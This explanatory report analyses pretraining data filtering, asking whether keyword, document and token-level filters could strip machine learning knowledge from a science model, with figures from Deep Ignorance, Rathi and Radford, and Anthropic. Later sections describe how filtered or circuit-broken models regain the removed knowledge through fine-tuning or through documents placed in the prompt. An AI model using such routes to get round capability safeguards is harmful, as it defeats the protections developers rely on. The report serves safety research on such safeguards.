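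The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is a small language model that processes up to 8,192 tokens at once, so the effect of each word depends on the words around it. It was trained on 198,184 labelled documents. About two thirds were not about hazardous biology, and these included many papers on ordinary biology. A classifier can only learn where a boundary lies from examples on both sides of it, so a machine learning filter would need thousands of papers on statistics, optimization and numerical analysis as examples of text to keep.

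The last step is to choose a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* set it at 0.0105, so its filter removed any flagged document that the classifier gave more than a 1.05% chance of being hazardous. This removed 4.96% of documents in the second stage of training, which used 50 billion tokens with extra scientific text. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%, and the keyword list alone would have removed 9.36%.

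### Words that several fields share

Every word in this table would look reasonable on a list of machine learning terms. The sentences are invented, but similar ones are common in scientific papers.

| Word | Outside machine learning | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The kernel of a group homomorphism is a normal subgroup. | Every convolutional layer uses a 3×3 kernel. |
| Network | The river network drains most of the province. | The network has 48 layers. |
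| Training | Altitude training raised the runners' red blood cell counts. | Training took nine days on 512 chips. |
| Transformer | The transformer steps 11,000 volts down to 400. | The transformer processes 8,000 tokens at a time. |
| Regression | Regression of the tumour began in the third week. | We fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states. |
| Regularization | Regularization stabilizes the inversion of seismic data. | Stronger regularization lowered the validation loss. |

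Requiring two keywords is of limited help, because the ambiguous words also appear together in other fields. "The transformer feeds the low-voltage network" contains two of them but is about electricity. A sports science paper that reports a regression on training loads would also trigger the filter. Longer phrases can also be ambiguous. arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*, which defines the server's subject categories, uses "network architecture and design" for the wiring and protocols of the internet.

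A trained classifier can resolve most of these cases from context. The word "voltage" shows which meaning of "transformer" is intended, and "homomorphism" does the same for "kernel". Context helps much less with "regularization", because seismologists and machine learning researchers mean the same thing by it and may well use the same formula. The same is true of "regression" when it means curve fitting. In a paper on kernel ridge regression, "kernel", "ridge" and "regression" all have their machine learning meanings. Whether the paper belongs to machine learning or statistics depends on who wrote it and why, and a classifier has only indirect evidence of that, such as the paper's examples, notation and citations.

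The 40% rule from the biology filter would probably keep "kernel" and "regression" off a machine learning list, since so many of their uses are in other fields. Terms like "tokenizer" and "learning-rate warmup" would stay on it. That would suit a developer who only wants to remove knowledge specific to building large models. But a theoretical paper proving that a new optimizer converges faster might contain none of the listed terms. It could be written entirely in terms of step sizes, convexity and noisy gradients, and the filter would let it through as ordinary optimization.

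### Where arXiv draws the line

A classifier needs labelled examples, and arXiv has many because authors categorize their own papers. Its main machine learning category is cs.LG, which, according to the *Category Taxonomy*, covers all aspects of machine learning research and is also "an appropriate primary category for applications of machine learning methods". A study of tokenizers and a paper that uses a standard neural network to predict rainfall can therefore carry the same label. A classifier trained on that label would learn to remove both, although the developer of a science-only model would probably want to keep the rainfall paper.

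Plenty of machine learning papers also fall outside cs.LG. The statistics section has a machine learning category, stat.ML. The definition of signal processing includes both "signal processing for machine learning" and machine learning for signal processing, and the definition of systems and control includes reinforcement learning. The definition of audio and speech mentions deep learning. The definition of optimization and control (math.OC) doesn't mention learning, but papers on stochastic gradient methods fit naturally there. Authors can list a paper in several categories, one of which is primary. In the first half of 2023, the papers listed under machine learning or natural language processing spanned 123 primary categories.

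While studying the growth of arXiv, the physicist Contaldi (2026) wanted groups of papers that the boom in machine learning had not inflated, so he excluded every paper with a computer science listing. This is a sensible shortcut for counting papers but would be a terrible corpus filter, because half of the papers submitted in September 2026 had such a listing, including work on cryptography, databases and robotics. The line can also be arbitrary. Numerical analysis is a single category with two names, math.NA and cs.NA, so whether it counts as computer science depends on which name a program looks for. Even when Contaldi counted it as mathematics, he excluded about a fifth of its papers because they had another computer science listing.

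In *hep-th* (2018), researchers trained a program to sort physics papers into five neighbouring arXiv sections, including high-energy theory, gravitation and mathematical physics, using only their titles. It was right for 65.1% of 65,000 titles, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers thought that physicists in the field would struggle to match it. They expected better results from abstracts or full texts, and a corpus filter would have the full text. But the result suggests that many papers in adjoining specialities look alike on the surface, and machine learning and statistics are probably at least as close as gravitation and high-energy theory.

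Accuracy can also overstate how well a filter works. *Mapping Subsets of Scholarly Information* points out that if 1,000 of 100,000 documents belong to a category, a program that never assigns any document to it is right 99% of the time. Measuring precision and recall exposes this kind of failure, since the program's recall is zero.

### How web-scale taxonomies label machine learning pages

A science-only corpus would probably also include textbooks, lecture notes and web pages, whose authors don't assign them a category. Researchers have built general labelling schemes for such pages, and a developer might hope to use one as a ready-made filter.

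*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics, none of which is machine learning. Mathematics and statistics fall under "Science & Technology", and algorithms fall under "Software Development". The researchers put their own paper, which is about choosing training data for language models, under "Science & Technology". By the same rules, a tutorial with code for training a neural network could easily end up under "Software Development". Using these labels to remove machine learning would therefore also remove a great deal of other science or programming.

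The classifier's accuracy figures are good, but they are for an easier task than telling machine learning from its neighbours. A large language model labelled a sample of pages by topic, and a much smaller classifier learned to imitate it. The small classifier matched the large model's topic for 93.5% of pages on average and 87.1% for the worst topic. These figures cover only the 86% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. Pages on the border between machine learning and statistics would presumably often be among those left out, if each field had its own label.

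A finer scheme comes from Hojel, Pust, Romanski and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, who labelled 23.6 billion web pages with subject codes like those in a library. The first digit gives a broad area (5 for science), the second narrows it (51 for mathematics) and the third narrows it again (512 for algebra). To check the labels, they measured how often different language models agreed, using a version of Cohen's kappa:

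$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two models agree on 64% of pages and chance would give 10%, kappa is 0.6.

Agreement fell quickly as the subjects got narrower, even among capable models. On 871 pages about science and technology, kappa was 0.92 for the first digit, 0.81 for the first two and 0.60 for all three. Those figures are for the model that produced the training labels. A larger model did somewhat better, with 0.70 for all three digits. The test was lenient, because each model could give a page two labels and one match was enough.

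The codes are meant to be compatible with the Dewey Decimal system, in which machine learning is 006.31 and statistics is 519.5. With only three digits, machine learning would fall under 006, which also covers computer graphics, so a filter that removed 006 would remove pages on both. It would also miss any page on neural networks that the labelling model had put under statistics or programming.

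Hojel and colleagues also applied their labels to FineMath, a collection that other researchers had selected with a classifier for mathematical web pages. Mathematics was one of the two labels on only 61.9% of its pages. Many of the others were about physics or economics. Those pages may still belong in the collection, since a physics page can contain a lot of good mathematics. But a classifier for machine learning content would probably pick up neighbouring subjects in the same way, and a filter that used it would delete them.

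### Papers that belong to two fields

Suppose a climate paper about rainfall is 10,000 tokens long and spends 1,500 of them on how its authors trained a neural network. A filter that works on whole documents must either remove all 10,000 tokens or leave the 1,500 in the corpus. Wettig and colleagues told their labelling model to pick the most prominent topic, and a filter using those labels would keep this paper. A classifier trained on cs.LG labels might well remove it.

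A filter with 95% precision could still delete a great deal of climate science. If the people who label the test set count the paper as machine learning, removing it is a correct decision, and the loss of its 8,500 tokens about rainfall isn't counted as an error.

A filter is also more likely to remove long documents by mistake. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier couldn't process very long texts all at once, so it scored them in chunks, and the filter removed the whole document if any chunk exceeded the threshold. If each chunk of a text that isn't about machine learning has an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a paper of three chunks has a $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%, chance of removal, and a textbook of thirty chunks has a 79% chance. Such a filter would almost certainly remove a regression textbook with one chapter on neural networks. This is one reason to consider removing passages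 or single tokens instead of whole documents.

How much this matters depends on how many scientific papers use machine learning. Contaldi counted 39,267 new arXiv papers in September 2026. Authors had listed 5,730 of them (15%) in cs.LG, the machine learning category, 6,008 in artificial intelligence, and 2,880 in natural language processing. These categories overlap by an unknown amount, so between 15% and 37% of the papers were in at least one of them.

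These figures are only a loose guide to how many scientists use machine learning. They include research on machine learning itself, and they omit papers whose authors trained a network but listed the work only under chemistry or astronomy. arXiv also covers little medicine or laboratory biology. The trend is clearer. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the number of papers listed in cs.LG grew by about 18% a year, compared with 8% for papers with no computer science listing. A filter will probably have to deal with more mixed papers every year, and a classifier trained on older papers will have to handle terms that were not in its training data.

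### What the errors would cost

Suppose a science corpus has 500 billion tokens. Machine learning text makes up 20 billion, and neighbouring text on statistics, optimization and computational science makes up 50 billion. The other 430 billion cover the rest of science. Suppose also that the filter has 98% recall and 44% precision, the figures for the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

The filter removes $0.98 \times 20 = 19.6$ billion tokens of machine learning text and misses 0.4 billion. Since those 19.6 billion are 44% of everything it removes, it removes $19.6 / 0.44 = 44.5$ billion tokens in total. The other 24.9 billion tokens it removes are not about machine learning, so the filter removes more text on other subjects than machine learning text.

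The harm to the model depends heavily on where those 24.9 billion tokens come from.

| Share of wrongly removed text that is neighbouring text | Neighbouring text lost | Other science lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (spread evenly over the corpus) | 2.6 billion tokens (5%) | 22.3 billion tokens (5%) |
| 50% | 12.5 billion (25%) | 12.5 billion (3%) |
| 80% | 20.0 billion (40%) | 5.0 billion (1%) |
| 100% | 24.9 billion (50%) | 0 |

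The classifier's false positives are unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects, because a page about kernel regression looks more like machine learning than a page about beetles does. An even spread would be tolerable, but if nearly all the errors fall on the neighbouring fields, the corpus loses about half of its statistics, optimization and computational science. Within those fields, survey sampling and queueing theory would mostly survive, while Gaussian processes, stochastic optimization and adjoint methods could disappear almost completely.

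The 44% is the precision of the keyword list alone, although *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to a classifier. The list's precision was 58% on a test set of biology papers, rewritten versions of them, and text from a few other subjects. Adding web pages that the list had already flagged lowered it to 44%. A language model classified only about 11% of roughly 75,000 such pages as on target, so the list's precision on the open web was much lower than either figure. A science-only corpus is more like the first test set. At 58% precision, the filter in the example would wrongly remove about 14 billion tokens instead of 25 billion.

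The 98% may be optimistic because the researchers measured it partly on papers from the collection that supplied the keywords and on rewritten versions of those papers. Machine learning text scattered through engineering theses and software manuals will be harder to catch, so more than 0.4 billion tokens would probably get through.

Precision also changes with the size of the neighbouring fields, even if the filter treats each document the same way. If the sizes were swapped, so that the corpus had 50 billion tokens of machine learning and 20 billion of neighbouring text, a filter that removed 98% of the machine learning would have a precision of 83% even though it also removed half of the neighbouring text. A developer should therefore measure what share of statistics and optimization the filter removes, rather than rely on precision alone.

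### Moving the threshold

A simple model shows how much neighbouring text a developer might save by raising the threshold, and how much more machine learning text would get through. Suppose the classifier's scores for neighbouring text follow a bell curve, and its scores for machine learning text follow another of the same width, centred $d$ standard deviations higher. With the threshold $t$ standard deviations above the centre of the neighbours' curve,

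$$\text{recall} = \Phi(d - t), \qquad \text{neighbouring text lost} = \Phi(-t),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its centre. The worst case in the table above, with 98% recall and half of the neighbouring text lost, corresponds to $t = 0$ and $d = 2.05$. Keeping $d$ fixed and moving $t$ gives the following results.

| Recall | Machine learning text missed | Neighbouring text lost | Precision |
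|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.1 billion tokens | 35.0 billion tokens (70%) | 36% |
| 98% | 0.4 billion | 25.0 billion (50%) | 44% |
| 90% | 2.0 billion | 11.0 billion (22%) | 62% |
| 80% | 4.0 billion | 5.6 billion (11%) | 74% |
| 50% | 10.0 billion | 1.0 billion (2%) | 91% |

The last few machine learning documents are by far the hardest to remove without also removing neighbouring text. Raising recall from 98% to 99.5% removes another 0.3 billion tokens of machine learning text, along with another 10 billion tokens of neighbouring text. Lowering recall from 98% to 90% keeps 14 billion more tokens of neighbouring text but lets through another 1.6 billion tokens of machine learning text.

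Real classifiers show the same pattern, sometimes more sharply. Hojel and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier to find mathematics on the web and tested it on pages from sites that people had checked. At a threshold of 0.5, it found 74.6% of these pages and flagged 3.8% of the whole web sample. At 0.1, it found 98.5% and flagged 47.9%. They built the classifier to collect mathematics, but using it to remove almost all of the mathematics would mean deleting nearly half the sample.

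A better classifier helps more than a better threshold. In the bell-curve model, raising $d$ from 2.05 to 3 cuts the loss of neighbouring text at 98% recall from 25 billion tokens to 8.6 billion, and raising it to 4 cuts the loss to 1.3 billion. Hojel and colleagues saw a large gain of this kind when they replaced the word-based classifier with labels from a language model. Its mathematics label found 98.0% of the test pages while flagging only 0.5% of the web.

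That result is encouraging, but the task was easier than separating machine learning from statistics, which resembles it. Most of the web looks nothing like mathematics, and the test pages came from plainly mathematical sites. Agreement fell to 0.60 for the narrowest subjects, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the categories themselves, and a more capable classifier can't fix that. If a developer hasn't decided whether kernel regression counts as machine learning, the labels will be inconsistent and the classifier will learn the inconsistency. A written rule such as "remove only text about designing or training large models" would help, because it moves the boundary away from the shared mathematics to where the vocabularies differ more.

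A developer could also remove the neighbouring fields, which would avoid having to separate them from machine learning. Shilov and colleagues tried this with biology in Wikipedia, comparing a filter that removed only biology articles with a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The equivalent of the stricter filter for machine learning would remove all of statistics and optimization.

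## Does removing single tokens work better than removing whole documents?

A token-level filter could delete the 1,500 tokens about neural networks from that climate paper and keep the 8,500 about rainfall. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method to try to train models that knew biology but not medicine, and it worked better than deleting whole documents. This is the closest published parallel to removing machine learning while keeping statistics, but it is imperfect, mainly because medicine has more vocabulary of its own than machine learning does.

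Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities. They defined medicine as knowledge that would be useful in a clinic. They included symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, but excluded psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry.

Rathi and Radford used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. A document classifier marked 18% of them as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. A document filter would therefore delete about as much other text as medicine, and it would still leave scattered medical passages in the documents it kept. A model can learn from such passages. As an example, they cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI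 model trained on English pages, which picked up some basic French from the occasional quoted phrase.

### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

A token classifier learns from labelled tokens, but nobody had labelled the medical tokens by hand across millions of words. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to get labels from the internal activity of another language model.

For every token it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts such a list $x$ into a longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from $z$. *Position* (2025), which includes a primer on the method, describes a version that adds a penalty on the size of the entries. It minimizes

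$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt list. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes the entries of $z$ towards zero. The entries are called features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that such features are easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. Many of them respond to one recognisable subject.

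Rathi and Radford took an autoencoder with about 16,000 features from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection built for Google's Gemma 2 models. They then labelled tokens in three steps.

1. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical ones.
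2. A token counted as medical if at least two of the 600 features were four or more standard deviations above their average on it. One feature wasn't enough, because some respond to health in general and are also active on ordinary biochemistry.
3. The label then spread to neighbours. A token next to a medical one also became medical if at least one of the 600 features was active on it at all, and this step repeated until nothing changed.

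The third step is meant to catch phrases. In "insert the catheter", "catheter" might qualify by itself, and "the" and "insert" could then qualify too.

### A small classifier with context from both sides

Running a model with 9 billion weights and an autoencoder over a whole corpus would take far too much compute. Rathi and Radford used them to label only a sample, then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. The training set had 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from a pool of 128,000 papers and web pages.

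An ordinary language model processes text from left to right, so its activations for a word depend only on that word and the ones before it. A classifier using these activations can miss the words that show whether a "virus" infects people or computers, because they may come later in the sentence. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one running left to right and the other right to left, and joined their activations for each token. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of these activations, much as the word-based classifier's score is a weighted sum of word counts.

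They graded classifiers by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is close to zero if either of them is. A filter with 75% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.82. On web pages held back for testing, the final token classifier had an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on a larger general-purpose model. The document classifier's F1 of 0.941 doesn't make it the better filter, because it was tested on whether it could identify documents that focused on medicine. It could get full marks for a page that was half about something else.

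### Masking the loss or hiding the token

Once the classifier has flagged the medical tokens, there are two ways to keep a model from learning them. Loss masking changes the training score. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$, the training software minimizes

$$\sum_i m_i\,\ell_i,$$

with $m_i = 0$ for flagged tokens and $m_i = 1$ for the rest. The model gets no practice at predicting "catheter", but "catheter" is still part of the context when it predicts the next unflagged word. Token removal masks the loss in the same way and also replaces each flagged token with a marker for hidden text.

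Masking leaves sentences intact, but a model may still learn something about medical words by using them to predict other words. Removal prevents this and turned out to be the stronger filter, though it leaves gaps in sentences.

### What the filtered models could still do

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and measured their loss on medical papers, biology papers and a mixture of other papers. For models with 521 million weights, they varied the share of deleted tokens from 3% to 50%. When both filters raised the loss on medical papers by the same amount, the token filter raised the loss on biology papers less than the document filter did.

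Both filters worked better in larger models, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also found this for document filtering. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as a 1.8-billion-weight model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match one of the same size trained with document filtering.

Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about 84 times smaller, with around 22 million weights, and a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to one with around 330 million. The smallest model in the main series has far more than 22 million weights, so the 7,000 figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

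Loss masking changes the training loss directly, so measuring it by loss may overstate its effect. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on multiple-choice exams, after some fine-tuning on the format. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly but didn't lower scores in other sciences or the humanities. The gap between token and document filtering was much smaller on these exams than the 7,000 against 30 measured by loss, partly because models that score near chance can't do much worse.

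Open-ended health questions showed the difference between the filters more clearly. Token filtering made correct answers roughly ten to twenty times rarer than in the unfiltered model, while document filtering reduced them less. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the usual causes of botulism in adults. When it was asked how to tell a cold from Covid, its answer was that a cold means temperatures below 0°C, evidently because it had learned the word "cold" from text about the weather. A science-only model might similarly answer a question about transformer neural networks by describing electrical transformers.

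Rathi and Radford also found that masking was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training than when it started at the beginning.

### Teaching the subject back

Rathi and Radford tested how much harder filtering makes it to fine-tune a subject back into a model. They compared it with unlearning, which tries to remove a subject from a model that has already been trained. Their unlearning method scrambles the model's activations on medical text while leaving its activations on other text roughly unchanged. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did.

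The unlearned model started with about three times the medical loss of the model trained with token removal, but most of that difference disappeared within a few steps. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning, loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many.

By these figures, token filtering is nearly nine times as hard to undo as document filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reran the medical test on models with up to 1.03 billion weights and found it only 1.3 to 2.2 times as hard to undo. In the largest models, token filtering also did more than twice as much damage as document filtering to both biology and medicine, measured by loss on exam answers. *DETER* compared only one setting of each filter at that size, but its results seem to favor token filtering less clearly than Rathi and Radford's do.

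Another worry about filtering is that a model might need to know a subject to recognise it and decline to discuss it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

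Rathi and Radford suspect that the models learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A science-only model could probably learn to decline questions about tokenizers this way, but it might not recognise a machine learning question written entirely in the language of optimization, because every word would be familiar.

### Noisy labels and strict filters

The token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. If a classifier is right with probability $a$ and each decision flips with probability $r$, its new error rate is

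$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

With $a = 0.89$, flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and the first errors did the most harm.

Random flips may do less harm than the mistakes of a real filter for machine learning text, which would cluster by topic. The filter might miss nearly every paper on stochastic optimization while catching every paper on tokenizers. A model could then learn a whole topic from the missed papers, whereas random errors would have left only scattered words.

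Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or whole documents, which are easier to obtain than token labels. These classifiers were only slightly worse filters than those trained on token labels. A developer who wanted to remove machine learning text could therefore use arXiv's categories as document labels and still train a usable token filter.

A poor classifier can also work if its threshold is set very low. The filter then deletes nearly all of the medical text and much of everything else. Because it deletes a larger share of the medical text, a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. In tests on models with up to 521 million weights, stricter filters moved larger models closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, though performance fell on all subjects.

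This remedy suits a general web corpus better than a scientific one. In the bell-curve example above, filtering out 99.5% of the machine learning text also removed 35 of the 50 billion tokens on statistics, optimization and computational science. The model would have to learn all three from the remaining 15 billion. Larger models normally need more text, and a developer can't easily find more good papers on numerical analysis.

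### A physics paper with a neural network in it

A hypothetical 8,000-token paper measuring the mass of the top quark includes a 1,200-token methods section on the neural network the physicists used to pick out the right collisions. A document filter would either remove the paper and lose 6,800 tokens of physics, or keep it and leave the corpus with 1,200 tokens about training a neural network.

A token filter can treat each passage differently. The second column below is a guess at how a filter built like Rathi and Radford's would behave if machine learning were the target.

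| Passage | Tokens the filter would probably remove |
|---|---|
| The top quark decays in about $5 \times 10^{-25}$ seconds. | None |
| We trained a transformer with 12 attention heads for 40 epochs, with 2,000 steps of learning-rate warmup. | Nearly all |
| The parameters minimize $\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i;\theta))^2 + \lambda \sum_j \theta_j^2$. | Hard to predict |
| The network kept 94% of top-quark events. | "The network" |
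| We measure a mass of 172.5 GeV. | None |

For a paper like this, the token filter is clearly better because it removes the training recipe and keeps the physics. The sentence about top-quark events still makes sense when a marker replaces "The network". The token filter would also keep the regression textbook, except for some of its one chapter on neural networks.

The third row is harder because the same formula could appear in a geology paper. It is ridge regression with a curve $f$ in place of a straight line, and in this paper it describes how physicists trained a transformer.

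### Equations carry no mark of their field

Biology and medicine also overlap, but medicine has a large vocabulary that biologists seldom need. A filter can start with words like "catheter" and "dosage", then find much of the remaining medical text by spreading the label to their neighbours. Machine learning also has a distinctive vocabulary. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of autoencoder features, lists a feature in a small Gemma model for terms about training and prediction in machine learning. The tokens it promotes most strongly include "epoch" and "DataLoader", a component of training software. Another Neuronpedia entry, for a fine-tuned version of the model that Rathi and Radford used, describes a feature for deep learning and computer vision. The labelling method would probably work well on text about building and training networks.

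A token filter would have much less evidence for classifying equations. Neuronpedia describes features from an autoencoder of the same size as Rathi and Radford's, at the same layer of the same model. It describes one feature as responding to equations, particularly their coefficients, parameters and variables, and another as responding to mathematical and statistical notation, including optimization and derivatives. Neither description names a field. If the developer counts these features as machine learning, the filter will flag equations throughout physics. If not, it will keep equations in machine learning papers unless some other feature marks them.

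Descriptions of features related to statistics can also be unreliable. On Neuronpedia, one language model described a feature in this autoencoder as responding to terms about statistical analysis, and another described the same feature as responding to citations and bibliographic information. Rathi and Radford's check on descriptions would catch some of these cases, but a developer would face more of them than in medicine.

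Context helps the two-directional classifier label tokens, so it could flag the ridge formula in a paragraph about attention heads and leave it alone in one about seismic data. But this would hardly affect what the model knows, because the model would still learn the formula from the seismic text. Medicine is different because the right dose of a drug appears mostly in medical text, so deleting that text removes the fact from the training data.

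None of this is a serious problem for a developer who only wants to remove knowledge specific to building large models. But a token filter could miss the same optimizer proofs that a keyword list would, because it might delete only the few sentences that mention neural networks and leave the proof intact.

### Text about a subject and text that teaches it

Rathi and Radford raise a more general problem with their own method. Their classifier finds tokens related to medicine, but they want to remove whatever makes a model better at medicine. Some text could improve that ability without containing any medical knowledge, and a topic classifier would miss it. They think the tokens related to medicine and the tokens that improve the ability were mostly the same in their experiments, given how badly the filtered models did.

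That is plausible for medical exams, which depend heavily on facts, but less so for machine learning research, which also takes a good deal of general technical skill. A chapter on rounding errors or a guide to debugging parallel programs could help someone work out why a training run keeps failing, though neither is about machine learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Machine learning is a broad domain, but filtering may be less effective at removing the practical skill of getting a large training run to work.

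As one alternative, Rathi and Radford suggest estimating how much each piece of text contributes to the unwanted ability and deleting the pieces that contribute most. In principle, this would catch the chapter on rounding errors, though a science model may well need that chapter. The estimates may also not be good enough yet. A forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, describes a test on 25,000 fine-tuning documents. For every behaviour except refusal, deleting the 10% with the highest estimated influence worked no better than deleting 10% at random. The test concerned behaviours learned in fine-tuning, so influence estimates might still do better on knowledge learned in pretraining.

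## How much ability was left in models trained on filtered data?

Models trained on filtered data score much lower than unfiltered models on the filtered subject and almost as high on most others. But the loss is fairly easy to reverse. A filtered model can use the missing knowledge if it is in the prompt, and anyone who has the weights can restore much of it through further training with less than $100 of computing. All of these results come from biology, medicine, weapons and a few other subjects, or from models of proteins and DNA. Machine learning differs from those subjects mostly in ways that make it harder to filter.

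### What the models scored after filtering

*Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025 and revised in 2026, compares models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The keyword list removed 8.42% of documents from the first and longest stage of training. In the second stage, a strict filter again used the list alone, and a looser filter also used the classifier. The team repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model got the same amount of training.

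The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions on biology that would be useful background for making a biological weapon. Many of the answers are easy to guess. Choosing the longest option every time scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers dropped those questions and used the other 868. They also ran a version in which they hid the options from the model and compared the probabilities it gave to each of the four answers separately.

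| Test | No filter | Looser filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score 25% on either biology test, so with the options hidden the strict filter brought the model down to chance.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and also used WMDP questions. They report the threshold they chose (0.939) but not how much text it removed. Their main result is a 33% relative reduction in the score, which is easy to misread. In raw accuracy,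 the score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of the above-chance score that survived is

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67.$$

On a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered model would get 29 fewer right than the unfiltered one. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. By this formula, the unfiltered model could answer 11.6% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered one 7.7%. Even a filter that removed all of this ability would have lowered the unfiltered model's score by only about 9 points.

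On the same relative scale, the looser filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of the above-chance score when the answer options were shown and 84% when they were hidden. This difference suggests that some of the remaining score came from skill at choosing between options. The model trained with the looser filter still got 57% of the 405 guessable questions right. Chen and colleagues apparently kept such questions in their test, so part of the 5.8 points that remained in their result may have little to do with weapons.

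*Deep Ignorance* also tried to mislead the filtered model by adding documents full of false statements about hazardous biology to the training data. This tended to raise the model's score on most of the tests. False documents shouldn't teach true facts, so the paper suggests that the model may have become familiar with the style of the subject and exploited that. A model could do the same on a multiple-choice test about machine learning, especially if it knows plenty of statistics.

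Anthropic's experiment also suggests that a classifier's test score may not predict how well it filters training data. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on synthetic documents. The best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, which had an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second with 0.94. But when they filtered the corpus with the small model and used the large one as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without filtering. Filtering with the small model alone worked best. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic test documents.

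### Answers supplied in the prompt

Filtering changes what a model can recall, but has much less effect on how well it can use a document given in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but when given it they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

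The team partly prevented this with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on a chosen subject. A model with circuit breaking often failed even when the answer was in the prompt. But no combination of defences worked after the team fine-tuned the model on hazardous biology and then also gave it the abstract.

This matters a lot for a science-only model, because most models can now search for documents or read what a user pastes in. The test in *Deep Ignorance* only required the model to look up a fact. Finding the recommended learning rate in a training manual is a similar task, and a filtered model would probably manage it. Working out why a training run has failed takes more than looking something up. Even for that task, a model that already knew gradient descent, regularization and numerical error would have most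 of the background that a machine learning paper assumes. A model trained without hazardous biology has less of the background it needs when it reads a virology paper.

A developer who keeps the weights private can benefit from this by giving only trusted users a library of machine learning papers, but that doesn't work for a model anyone can download.

### Fine-tuning the subject back in

*Deep Ignorance* also tried to teach its models the missing biology. It fine-tuned each one for 10,000 steps on two passes through 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one at the end. None of the comparable attacks it found in earlier papers had run for more than 3,000 steps. Circuit breaking without filtering failed much sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, while the filtered models learned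 nothing about hazardous biology from the same text.

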